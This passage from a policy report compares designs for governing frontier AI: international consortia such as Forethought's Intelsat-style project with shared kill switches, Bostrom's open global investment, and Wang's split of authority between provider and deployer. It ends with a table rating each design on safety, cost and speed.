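Proposals for joint development are named after existing organisations. A "CERN for AI" would follow the European physics laboratory, whose members contribute according to national income and have one vote each. CERN publishes its results, so its design suits shared safety research better than a frontier model whose weights have to stay secret. An "Airbus for AI" would pool money from countries outside the United States, as European governments did to challenge American aircraft makers. To match Anthropic's estimated spending on training, ten countries would each have to pay about $2.4 billion a year.

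The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which members that invested more had more votes. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and ban the training of frontier models outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to the project's AI.

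The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four of the other eight founders. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

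This design addresses more directly than the others the conflict between stopping a model and keeping access to it. However, if one government can use its switch alone, any founder could cut off all the others, and if several have to agree, an emergency halt takes longer.

Forethought tentatively calls this the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, reduced innovation and abuse of power. This preference seems at odds with its earlier doubts about a single Western project, but a coalition is supposed to restrain its strongest member. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues for an explicitly temporary project run by several democracies, in case whoever builds AGI first ends up governing the world.

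The voting rules make the restraint look stronger than it is. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, where the US government could send in troops and try to disable the switches. The United States also has the least reason to join, since its companies already lead. Forethought answers that the other countries could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. That threat is credible only if the countries all stick to it, and one of them might not if Washington offered it a separate deal.

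Bostrom proposes a less ambitious way to share control, called open global investment. One or more private companies would develop AGI under the host country's rules, and people, funds and governments everywhere could buy shares. The host could block unsafe products but would promise not to seize the companies. Influential foreigners would have a financial reason to support the arrangement. It is the easiest of the multinational plans to start because it is, in Bostrom's words, "basically the status quo".

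Part of the argument is about fairness, and Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequal ownership would be. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, for a score of about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96.

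Global investment does better on this measure, but both scores are extremely unequal, and owning shares doesn't guarantee control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Dividends also don't protect access. A foreign government that owned part of Anthropic would still have lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June.

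#### Splitting authority between provider and user

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) divides control between a model's provider and the organisation that deploys it, according to what each knows. The provider limits what the model can do because it sees dangerous abilities first. The deployer decides whether a particular action goes ahead because it knows the circumstances and will have to answer for the result.

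Suppose a model at a benefits office recommends stopping a family's payments. The provider can train the model not to help with forgery, but the office, not the provider, knows that the family has an appeal pending. If the provider made the final decision, it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

Wang proposes attaching a record to each important action that shows whether the rules allowed it, what the system assumed, who approved it and what happened. The record would not depend on the provider's software, so the office could change models and keep its controls. That would help in a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when companies had to move their work in a hurry. The record would also be better evidence in court than a chat log.

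Wang supports this by comparing official frameworks. Those of Singapore, Japan and NIST, the US standards agency, give most of the responsibility to the organisation using AI. Canada's voluntary code divides it, and the European Union places more of it on the provider but keeps separate duties for users. The comparison shows that governments are unwilling to leave everything to providers, but not that users make good decisions. NIST's framework is also voluntary. Wang works for a Toronto company and devised the record system that the paper recommends.

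The split works well for ordinary mistakes but badly when the deployer intends harm. A deployer that wants to attack a power grid will approve its own actions. The only other checks are the provider's limits and the law, and the deployer can remove the provider's limits if the model's weights are published.

The Pentagon dispute is also a hard case for this design. Anthropic could describe its ban on autonomous weapons as a limit on an unreliable model, while the Pentagon could call the same ban interference in a military decision. When authority is split, someone has to rule on boundary cases, and for uses this serious that should be a legislature or a court.

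### The designs rated

These ratings are judgements about how each design would probably perform if a competent government adopted it. Safety and speed mean the same as in the rest of the comparison, but cost here means only the burden on the public budget relative to the ability obtained.

| Design | Safety | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer under law | **Good**, if the law covers internal models and gives outsiders the power to refuse. Fair until the tests improve | **Good.** Investors and customers pay for the model, and the state pays only for testers | **Fair.** A company can halt a hosted model in minutes, but foreign users can lose it just as fast |
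| State licensing | **Fair.** An outside body can refuse a launch, but China's checks focus on content and miss research models | **Good.** The state pays for a regulator and little else | **Fair.** The regulator can quickly order a hosted service offline, but nobody can recall published weights |
| National developer | **Poor** if the builder judges its own work. Fair with an independent checker | **Poor** at the frontier, where one country bears the whole cost. Fair for an adapted open-weight model | **Fair.** Access is secure against foreign orders, but officials may be slow to halt a public service |
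| Multinational consortium | **Fair.** Members have reason to watch one another, but nobody has tried it with AI | **Fair.** Members share the bill, but a frontier model is still expensive | **Fair.** Shared switches could halt a model quickly, while major decisions need broad agreement |
| Split authority | **Fair.** People who know the circumstances check each action, but many organisations lack the staff and some have bad intentions | **Good.** Users share the provider's costs and pay for their own controls | **Good** for blocking one action. Poor for a flaw in the model itself, which only the provider can fix for everyone |
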